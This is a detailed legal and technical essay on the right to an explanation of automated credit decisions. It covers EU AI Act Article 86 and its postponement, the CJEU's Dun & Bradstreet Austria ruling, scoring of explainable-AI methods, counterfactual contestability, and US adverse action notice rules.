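The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The system must fall under one of the Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition depends on her own view, so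 the bank cannot refuse her an explanation simply because it sees no harm. The right also applies when a person makes the final decision, such as an officer who refuses a loan after looking at the score.

An applicant who meets these conditions can ask the bank to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". If the bank answers that it automatically refuses anyone who scores below 450, she could point out that nobody has looked at her circumstances. She could ask how an officer assessed those circumstances if the bank answers that the officer weighed the score against the rest of the file. But the answer would be the same for every applicant who went through that procedure, and it need not mention anything in her file.

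The bank must also give her "the main elements of the decision taken". This phrase is more important but less clear, because it refers to the decision and not to the score. On a narrow reading, the main elements are that she scored 390 and needed 450. On a wider reading, they include the modest income, two years at her address and one missed payment that produced the 390. She would know to check whether she really missed a payment only if the bank followed the wider reading.

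The Act's preamble supports the wider reading. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that the explanation must give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC wants it to let consumers challenge decisions effectively, and the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written for companies, calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action. An applicant given only two numbers and a refusal would have no basis for doing either. A bank's lawyers could still defend the narrow reading, since a preamble guides interpretation but imposes no duties itself.

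Even on the wider reading, the bank need not disclose the weights, its refusal rates for migrants or its reasons for counting years at an address. It also need not tell her that an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough, so Article 86 does little for recourse. Article 86 also contains no procedure for reversing a decision. Steptoe describes a separate right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if someone has grounds to think that a company has broken it, but a wrong refusal does not necessarily break the Act.

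Article 86 also does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where other EU law already provides the right. For borrowers, the other relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Consumer Credit Directive, which the next section covers. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a contribution arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it is overshadowed by the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

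### Ten explanation methods scored against the Act

If the bank used a neural network, it would need a post-hoc method to find out what led to the 390. In April 2026, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul rated ten such methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They chose methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys and excluded inherently interpretable models.

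The researchers first decided which qualities each article calls for. For Article 86, they required an explanation to name only features that influenced the output, omit none that mattered, stay stable when the input barely changes and be short. They made resistance to deliberate manipulation a partial requirement and did not require the explanation to cover the model's full rationale. They then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each quality. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed all of them after going back to the literature.

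The calculation for DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, shows how the scoring works. A rating of 5 counts as 1.0 and a rating of 1 as 0.2. DiCE gets 1.0 for naming only relevant features and 0.6 for missing none, so its faithfulness score is the average, 0.8. It gets 0.2 for stability, because different runs produce different counterfactuals, and 0.8 for resistance to manipulation, which has half the weight of stability. Its robustness score is therefore (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4. It gets 0.8 for brevity, and the average of faithfulness, robustness and brevity is 0.67.

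SHAP scores highest for Article 86 (0.80), for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76). LIME scores only 0.40 for Article 86 on the researchers' ratings, because its random sampling can give different explanations of the same case and a deployer could easily manipulate it. A bank choosing between the two would have good reason to prefer SHAP.

The exact figures are less reliable. Sovrano and colleagues found the same rankings when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary their own ratings, which are more debatable. They also warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to those of the other methods. SHAP's high rating for stability applies to a fixed model and input, but its results also depend on the comparison the deployer chooses.

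No affected person or credit officer took part, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone could use the explanations. All ten methods describe how a model behaves, but the first half of Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure. That role depends on how the bank organises its work, so the bank has to write that part of the explanation itself.

### What authorities can see

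Authorities get far more information than anyone else outside the provider. Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how the system complies with the Act. It covers the system's design and general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data and the test results. A market surveillance authority can also ask for the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. For a bank, this authority is normally its financial supervisor.

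With this material, an authority could find out whether the address feature disadvantages migrants, and could order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. The authority could not give the file to the applicant or a newspaper, because the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and source code.

The Omnibus lets small mid-cap companies, the size class above small and medium-sized enterprises, use the simplified technical documentation form already open to smaller firms. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, now request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay. These bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it. The Commission's AI Office can now order operators it supervises to give access to their systems and explain them, and it must publish the main content of its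 decisions on breaches. Its supervision mostly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and excludes some financial systems.

All of this depends on having an authority to read the information. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed one.

### What the public can look up

The Act also provides for a public EU database of high-risk systems. For each system, the provider enters its own name, the system's purpose, a concise description of the data and operating logic, and the countries where the system is available. The provider also enters the instructions for use, so a journalist can read much of what the bank's staff read, including any figures on accuracy for particular groups.

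The public database has large gaps. Entries on police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a section that only authorities can open, and critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally. Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, with a summary of their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but private deployers need not. A bank must also make such an assessment for credit scoring, but it sends the results to the authority. The tenants' group that worries about the address feature could therefore learn that the scoring product exists, but not that its own bank uses it or how many people the bank refuses. The database only partly meets the demand for public justification, because it provides some material for a debate but registration involves no hearing or invitation to comment.

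The database also covers some systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Credit scoring systems cannot use this exemption because they profile people. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register exempted systems. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national delegations, it argued that companies would save money and that authorities could still demand the provider's assessment and overrule it. According to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), the negotiators dropped the proposal.

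Lawmakers kept the registration on the grounds that it is crucial for public accountability, but they deleted the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of countries where the system is available. The public can still see which exemption the provider relied on, but it has to trust that an authority will ask for the reasoning.

### What the postponement covers

Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed the application of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law. Lawmakers cited delays to technical standards and to the appointment of national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

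Article 86 is outside those sections, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. According to the Commission's presentation, no system therefore counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies, and Article 86 has no practical effect before then.

| Duty | Audience | Formal date for Annex III systems | Practical start |
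|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and their overseers | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation | Authorities | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Affected people | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, on the Commission's reasoning |
| Registration | The public | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, if the same reasoning holds |

The presentation concerned the proposal and does not bind any court, but the final law kept the feature the argument depends on. A refused applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, but this would be weak because Annex III only lists the systems to which Article 6 refers. An applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 should therefore rely on other laws.

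Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but private deployers have no such deadline. If the bank puts its score into service in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, the wording suggests that its customers would never gain a right under Article 86 to an explanation of that score. It is less clear whether they would gain that right if the bank keeps the design but retrains the model on new loans each year, so that the 50-point penalty becomes 60.

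## The Austrian credit score case: what one refused customer is owed

Until Article 86 takes practical effect, borrowers in the EU who want an explanation have to rely mainly on the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. The leading judgment on what it entitles them to is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided on 27 February 2025.

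### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

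The company had given the customer only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it held that the company had met its obligations. The company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

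Even a true statement about equal weighting would be of little use. If the bank from the first section told its refused applicant that income, time at her address and missed payments counted equally, she still wouldn't know how many points each had added to or taken off her score. In CK's case, there were also clear signs that the company's information was wrong. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, and explained it badly, but the operator had refused her based on an assessment that she couldn't afford 10 euros a month.

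CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court to have the 2019 ruling enforced. That court needed to specify what the company had to hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (if, say, everyone between 25 and 34 counted as the same age)

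The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With this list, she could check whether the company had used the formula it disclosed, because that formula would have to reproduce the other scores too. But the list could contain other people's personal data, and the company regarded its method as a trade secret. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this CK could demand.

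### The law before the judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people obtain the data an organisation holds on them, and Article 15(1)(h) adds "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Only recital 71, in the preamble, explicitly mentions a right to an explanation.

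This wording started a dispute among legal scholars in 2017. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision amounts to a right to explanation. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided.

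Another defence for credit agencies was that they only sold scores to the businesses that made the decisions. The CJEU rejected it in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. As Górski summarises the ruling, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This matters because the agency knows how it calculated the score, and the phone shop usually doesn't. The CJEU had put CK's case on hold until it decided the SCHUFA case.

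### What the Court decided

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. The court relied partly on the GDPR's different language versions, where "meaningful" appears as "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian, and it treated these meanings as complementary. It gave more weight to the purpose of the right, reasoning that people who do not understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot properly use their right to contest it.

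A company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to someone's personal data to reach the result. For CK, this meant that if the Vienna court confirmed that there had been two different results, Dun & Bradstreet would have to give her the credit profile it had really used and explain why it differed from the one it had shown her.

In paragraph 59, the judges held that a company cannot comply just by sending the customer a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. This follows from the purpose of the right, since a formula that CK couldn't follow wouldn't help her contest the refusal. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it either, so a bank that uses a neural network has to find a simpler way to explain it.

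The paragraph does not make formulas worthless. It concerns complex ones, and the invented bank's sum of three terms is not complex. An applicant who received it together with her own data could recalculate her 390 points in a minute. (Whether the public should be able to read a program's code is a different issue, which the BOSCO case in Spain raised.)

In paragraph 62, the CJEU says the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The reasons are in the two preceding paragraphs, where the judges wanted companies to find simple ways of conveying the rationale and customers to understand which of their data the company had used. A sentence such as "with an income of 45,000 euros, we would have approved you" achieves the first aim and part of the second. But the word "could" leaves the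 assessment to the national court, and the sentence must describe the calculation that the company really applied, so a what-if account of CK's favourable score would have been useless to her.

The what-if account also does not have to help customers check whether their data are correct. The judges held that the opening words of Article 15(1) already cover this by giving people access to their data. For the bank's applicant, that separate right is probably more useful than the explanation, because a copy of her file would show the missed payment.

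The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide the dispute and did not go through the expert's list item by item. Its interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people a right of access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. Instead, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the competent regulator or court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the customer sees all of it, part of it or none. Even if the customer sees none of it, they must still be told something.

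So the company no longer decides for itself whether its secret outweighs the customer's right. The procedure also lets a court check the explanation without publishing the formula. A judge who has both the formula and the company's letter to CK can have an expert compare them, and could also look at other people's scores. But CK would have to trust the comparison, and the public would learn only what the court chose to put in its ruling.

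Courts have since held companies to the procedure. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports a case from May 2025 in which a different Austrian agency pleaded trade secrecy. The Federal Administrative Court repeatedly asked the agency to submit the information it wanted to protect, but the agency never did. The agency had also denied making automated decisions, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent businesses a score rating the complainant's creditworthiness as very good. The court rejected the trade secrecy plea and gave the agency four weeks to provide an explanation.

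### How much detail national courts require

The CJEU left open how detailed an explanation has to be, and national courts have begun to decide this. The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, went further than the CJEU. According to the editor's summary of LG Bayreuth (2025), an agency has to explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and trade secrecy does not exempt it.

In late 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA must explain a woman's credit score to her but can withhold its formula and statistical comparison groups. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she applied for a loan of 5,000 euros in 2018. SCHUFA had no record of any missed payments but gave her a score of 85.96 percent, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the lender refused her. SCHUFA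 answered her questions with a general list of the kinds of data it used. The court ruled that this was too abstract, as the press release circulated by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, confirms. SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on her score, say why they predict repayment and explain how changes in them would alter the result.

A ranking with reasons would help the bank's applicant more than a single what-if sentence. She would learn that the missed payment and the short time at her address both counted against her, and she could check both. But the ranking depends on what she is compared with, as the first section explained for SHAP, so SCHUFA still has some freedom over which factor comes first.

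SCHUFA may have found a simpler solution. In April 2025 it announced a new score that uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points that consumers can add up themselves. The Wiesbaden judges cited the announcement as a reason to doubt that the old method still needed so much protection. Explaining a score like this is nearly the same as giving its formula, which removes most of the difficulty the CJEU had to address.

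In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority found that a score from the agency KSV1870, which had led to a customer being refused an energy contract, was unlawful. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented the customer, reports that the authority demanded an explanation and also banned the agency from scoring him again without his consent. The decision was not final. It shows a limit of the right to an explanation, because a company can explain an automated decision well and still have had no right to make it.

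In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled for an agency in a dispute over a customer's credit score. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the customer had demanded the general economic statistics used in his score, arguing that they were linked to his age and place of residence. The court held that these statistics are not his personal data, so he cannot obtain them through the ordinary right of access. It left open whether the agency must disclose them as part of the logic of the decision.

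### A separate right for borrowers

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which Lawplayer reproduces, gives consumers a separate right to ask a lender for "a clear and comprehensible explanation" if an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can also express their point of view and have the lender review the application. EU countries were due to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. It would probably not have helped CK, who wanted a phone contract and not a loan.

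Górski points out that the Directive's right requires only that automated processing be "involved", so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer approve each result. Under the GDPR, people still have to show that the decision was based solely on automated processing, even if SCHUFA made this easier. Górski also concludes that this right displaces Article 86 of the AI Act in credit scoring. If that is correct, a refused borrower loses little, since the Directive covers the logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision.

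The Directive also restricts what lenders may consider. According to the European Parliament's summary, they must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may not use social networks as an external source. The invented bank might struggle to show that an applicant's years at her address are a financial circumstance. She could raise that objection only if the explanation mentioned her address.

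### The counterfactual method

The what-if account in paragraph 62 closely resembles a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. They wanted to explain automated decisions without opening the black box, and they thought that counterfactuals could also help people contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the original method as a search for the closest input on the other side of the decision boundary. As a formula, this is:

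x_c = the x′ that minimises ‖x − x′‖, subject to d̂(x′) ≠ d̂(x)

Here x is the person's recorded data, x′ is an altered version, d̂ is the system's decision for given data, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two versions. In practice, most programs find an x′ that is close to x but may not be the closest.

As the first section showed, the bank would have approved its applicant with an income of 45,000 euros, with eight years at her address, or with one more year there and no missed payment, but not with a clean payment record alone. Which of these options the method returns depends on how the bank measures distance. If it adds up the changes, counting income in thousands of euros, the income option has a distance of 15, the address option 6 and the combined option 2. The method would then return the combined option, so the bank would tell her about the missed payment.

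Adding euros to years makes little sense, so the bank might first divide each change by the amount that feature typically varies among its customers. If those amounts are 20,000 euros, four years and half a missed payment, the distances become 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. The closest counterfactual is now the higher income, and the bank tells her nothing about the missed payment. Both results follow the formula. In paragraph 62, the CJEU did not say which variation a company should report, so a court that accepts such an account would do well to ask how the company chose it.

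### Why an explanation rarely shows that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that a counterfactual cannot show that a decision was wrong, even if the company chose it honestly, and that the same is true of LIME and of a third method called Anchors. Their argument starts by distinguishing three decisions about the same person:

- The normatively correct decision depends on the fact that the decision-maker would like to know. If y = 1 means that she would repay, the bank should lend if y = 1.
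- The epistemically correct decision is the best one given her features. The bank should lend if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x repays, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.
- The actual decision uses the model's estimate, p̂, and the recorded data, x̃, which may contain errors. The bank lends if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.90 and 93 percent of people with her true features repay. If the model estimates 0.88, the refusal is epistemically wrong, but it is still normatively right if she would later have lost her job and defaulted. "Correct" here means only that a decision fits the bank's own aims. Someone who thinks 0.90 is too strict, or that banks should not count years at an address, needs a different argument.

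From these definitions, the researchers derive four levels of contestability, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate for some similar person | LIME, with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision for some similar person | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a sound intuition |
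| Epistemic contestability | The decision about her, given her true features | Errors in her data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Normative contestability | The judgment about whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model leaves out |

An explanation only describes the model, so it has to be combined with an intuition about how the model should behave. If LIME reports that a higher income lowered someone's score, this suggests a mistake only to a person who believes that a higher income should raise it. Such beliefs can be wrong, since very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment. But the researchers assume the intuition is sound and show that the explanation still proves too little.

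Their counterexamples use a model with one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and τ is 0.5, so the bank should lend to people whose x is at least 0.5. The flawed model estimates 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. It therefore approves people whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses the rest. Two people count as similar if their values of x differ by less than 0.1.

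The model refuses a person at 0.20, and a counterfactual shows her that it would have approved her at 0.26. She correctly reasons that people so alike should get the same decision, so one of the two decisions must be wrong. Her refusal was correct, and the mistake is the approval at 0.26, where the true probability of repayment is only 0.26.

LIME establishes even less. Around a person at 0.60, it correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, when the estimate should rise. The estimates there are wrong, since the model gives a person at 0.55 a probability of 0.9. But the bank should approve everyone near 0.60, and the model does, so these errors cause no wrong decisions there.

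Anchors searches for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision. For a person at 0.55, it could return the rule that the model approves anyone between 0.25 and 0.75. A loan officer who knows that people below 0.5 are bad risks can see that this rule leads to wrong approvals, for example at 0.49, even though the approval at 0.55 is right.

The researchers also found such a conflict in a real set of 1,000 German credit records. One of their models refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for a larger loan should hardly make anyone a better risk, so something is wrong with the model, though perhaps only with the approval at 1,382. The researchers had deliberately let this model fit its training data too closely, and it was right in just 68 percent of cases. Approving everyone would have been more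 accurate, since 70 percent of the applicants in the data were good risks. The example shows what such a conflict looks like, but it is little evidence of how often customers of a real bank would meet one.

The argument is logically convincing but narrower than the paper's title suggests. A mistake about a similar person makes a mistake about the applicant more likely, but the theorems do not measure by how much. The paper also sets discrimination aside. If a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved the applicant had she been of a different race, she has a strong complaint even if the refusal was based on the best prediction available.

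How much the objection matters also depends on what the applicant wants to achieve. An absurd counterfactual about the loan amount is not enough to overturn a decision, but it surely meets Huang and Grote's lower standard, which requires only enough evidence to trigger a review. The CJEU requires an explanation so that people can contest a decision, and they can begin to do that before they have proved their case.

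### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that reach the upper two levels. The simplest is proof that the bank used incorrect data. If the model is sound and would have approved the applicant on her true data, the bank has to accept that the refusal was wrong or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To show this, she needs to see her data and have some way to test what decision the corrected data would have produced.

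Another kind is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank repeats the training 100 times with different choices, and 70 of the resulting models refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If she deserves a refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if she deserves the loan, 70 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her. In general, the chance is at least

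θ = min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

The result assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The bank could reply that the 30 percent is the chance of picking a model that would approve her, but it has already picked one that refused her, and the 30 models that would approve her may be mistaken. Multiplicity is therefore better evidence that a refusal was arbitrary than that it was wrong. That seems a good reason for a person to review her file, but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically.

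The last kind, overruling evidence, consists of facts that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A borrower might produce a signed contract for a better job. The researchers prove that the best possible decisions based on more information contain, on average, no more mistakes than the best possible decisions based on less. In practice, the bank has no model for the new facts, so the applicant has to persuade an officer that they matter. Applicants also volunteer only the facts that help them, so an officer who always gives way to such evidence could make worse decisions than the model.

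The researchers say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all three already. The case for the first and the last is fairly strong. People can obtain their data under Article 15, and the right to express a point of view would mean little if they couldn't add facts. For multiplicity, the researchers rely on the duty in recital 71 to minimise errors. This looks harder to defend after CK's case, because the CJEU requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, and the company never applied the other 99 models to anyone. Training those models would also be expensive, since each would have to meet the same standards of fairness as the one in use.

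### Letting applicants ask the questions

To test corrected data, applicants need to put their own what-if questions to the model, and Huang and Grote propose allowing them a limited number of these queries. The applicant would then choose which variation to test, whereas paragraph 62 lets the company choose. Huang and Grote suggest that she either test her suspicions in order of plausibility or spread the queries over different kinds of features, such as financial and demographic ones.

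The second approach can fail when a refusal depends on more than one error. Suppose again that the bank's file wrongly lists a missed payment and understates her time at the address by a year. If she corrects only the payment, she gets 440 points, and if she corrects only the address, she gets 400. Both queries return a refusal, and she might give up. She reaches 450 only if she corrects both in the same query. A case worker, whom Huang and Grote want to provide anyway, would probably know to correct everything at once.

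The bank's formula also shows why the allowance has to be small. If the bank answers with scores, an applicant who knows the formula is a weighted sum can work out the whole formula with three queries. She raises her income by 1,000 euros and sees the score go up by 4, then changes each of the other two features in the same way. Her original score of 390 gives her the rest of the formula. Answers of "approved" or "refused" reveal much less, but they are less useful to her. The CJEU's balancing procedure could settle this kind of conflict, with a regulator deciding how many queries a company must answer and in what form.

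### Reasons in place of mechanisms

Górski would drop technical explanations for consumers altogether. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, lawyers who saw the output of explanation software were unsure what to make of it, and tax lawyers found it completely unlike the explanations they normally worked with. Górski concludes that sending such material to borrowers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender complies formally and the borrower learns nothing useful.

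Górski proposes a legal justification instead, borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. However a judge reached her conclusion, she has to set out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that leads from them to the result. If she relied on an expert, she cannot just write that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank that bought a score should state which facts it considered, why they are relevant to repayment, which legal and contractual provisions apply and how the score fitted into its decision.

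Such a letter would clearly be better for the refused applicant than a SHAP chart. It would also expose the address feature to criticism, because the bank would have to defend it in words. The Wiesbaden court requires something close to this when it asks why each factor predicts repayment.

The weakness, as with Esposito's view of explanation, is that a justification can be convincing without being true. A judge's reasons carry weight partly because a higher court can test them against the law and the evidence, whatever her private motives. A credit score has no such independent basis, because the calculation is the reason for the refusal. CK had already received an account that did not match the assessment used against her, and the CJEU insisted on an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to address this problem.

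Górski recognises part of this problem. He suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation software, but warns that they sometimes present false information as fact. As a safeguard, he proposes a layer of expert-written logical rules for common credit cases. These rules might stop a letter from citing an income that is not in the file. Someone at the bank or the regulator would still have to examine the model to find out whether income decided the case, and would need the technical methods that Górski wants to keep away from the borrower.

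## US credit refusals: mandatory reasons and the Apple Card dispute

Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and a 1976 amendment gave refused applicants a right to reasons. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2011), the government's official journal, a lender can either include its reasons in the refusal letter, which bankers call an adverse action notice, or use the letter to tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains.

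Before the act, credit managers relied on "judgment" and "intuition", and women typically needed a male co-signer even if they were the family's main earner, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The Senate committee that worked on the 1976 amendment expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to be able to correct the mistake if the lender had acted on wrong information. One of its examples of a useful reason was short residence in the area.

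A notice can deter discrimination even if the applicant never reads it, because someone at the bank still had to justify the refusal. To help correct a mistake, the notice must be detailed enough for the applicant to recognise the wrong entry.

### From a score to a list of reasons

Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under the wording reproduced by BankersOnline, the lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the invented bank lent in the United States, it would have to tell its applicant more than that she scored 390 and needed 450, although that might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

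Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must instead be factors that the score actually used, and the bank may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It has to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she can't see what it has to do with repayment. The CFPB doesn't require a particular number of reasons, but it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. If the applicant's score is high enough but a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons have to come from the officer's review.

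However, the bank need not tell her how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The whole explanation could be "income, length of residence, missed payments". This is cruder and less useful for planning than the what-if account that the CJEU suggested in the Austrian case. But unlike the letter about income, it would point this applicant to her payment record and show her that the bank considers how long she has lived at an address.

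If the missed payment came from a credit agency's file, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the bank to tell her that it used a credit report. If the bank used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if one is the number of recent credit inquiries). The CFPB does not accept those factors as a substitute for the bank's own reasons, because what lowered her score may not be why the bank refused her. Being able to check the file matters because errors are fairly common. The New York report cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, which found that 5 percent of consumers had credit report errors serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing.

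### The top reason depends on the comparison

To choose the principal reasons, a lender has to rank the factors, and as with SHAP, the ranking depends on whom it compares the applicant with. The CFPB expressly allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also accepts any method that produces results substantially similar to either of these.

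These two methods can produce different results. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has spent seven years at one address and has missed 0.1 payments. (These are not the customers from the first section.) The refused applicant earns 30,000 euros, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Compared with the average applicant, she scores 10 × 4 = 40 points lower on income, 5 × 10 = 50 lower on years at her address and 0.9 × 50 = 45 lower on missed payments. Suppose also that the people who barely passed average 34,000 euros, four years and half a missed payment. Compared with them, she scores 16 points lower on income, 20 lower on years and 25 lower on missed payments.

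The bank could also compare her with the values that earn the most points. If it gives no extra points for income above 60,000 euros or residence beyond ten years, she falls 120 points short on income, 80 on length of residence and 50 on missed payments.

| Comparison | Income | Years at address | Missed payments | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | 16 | 20 | 25 | Missed payments |
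| All applicants | 40 | 50 | 45 | Years at address |
| Best countable values | 120 | 80 | 50 | Income |

Her file, the formula and her 390 points are the same in every row, but each row ranks a different one of the three factors first. The first two rows use methods that the CFPB accepts. The bank would find it hard to defend the last row under the CFPB's comment, because its ranking does not resemble either of the others.

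If a score used only three factors, the bank could list them all, and their order would hardly matter. But when a score uses thirty factors and the bank has room to list only four, the comparison determines which ones the applicant hears about.

Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed seems the most sensible way to explain a refusal, since it shows where she fell short of those who got the loan. The average applicant may be far above the pass mark, and a perfect one is even further above it. When she is compared with a perfect applicant, income looks like her main problem largely because the bank rewards income over a wide range.

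### What a list of reasons takes for granted

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined these notices in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They group counterfactual explanations and principal reasons together because both highlight a few features of a case and leave out the rest. They argue that such explanations are useful only if several easily overlooked assumptions hold.

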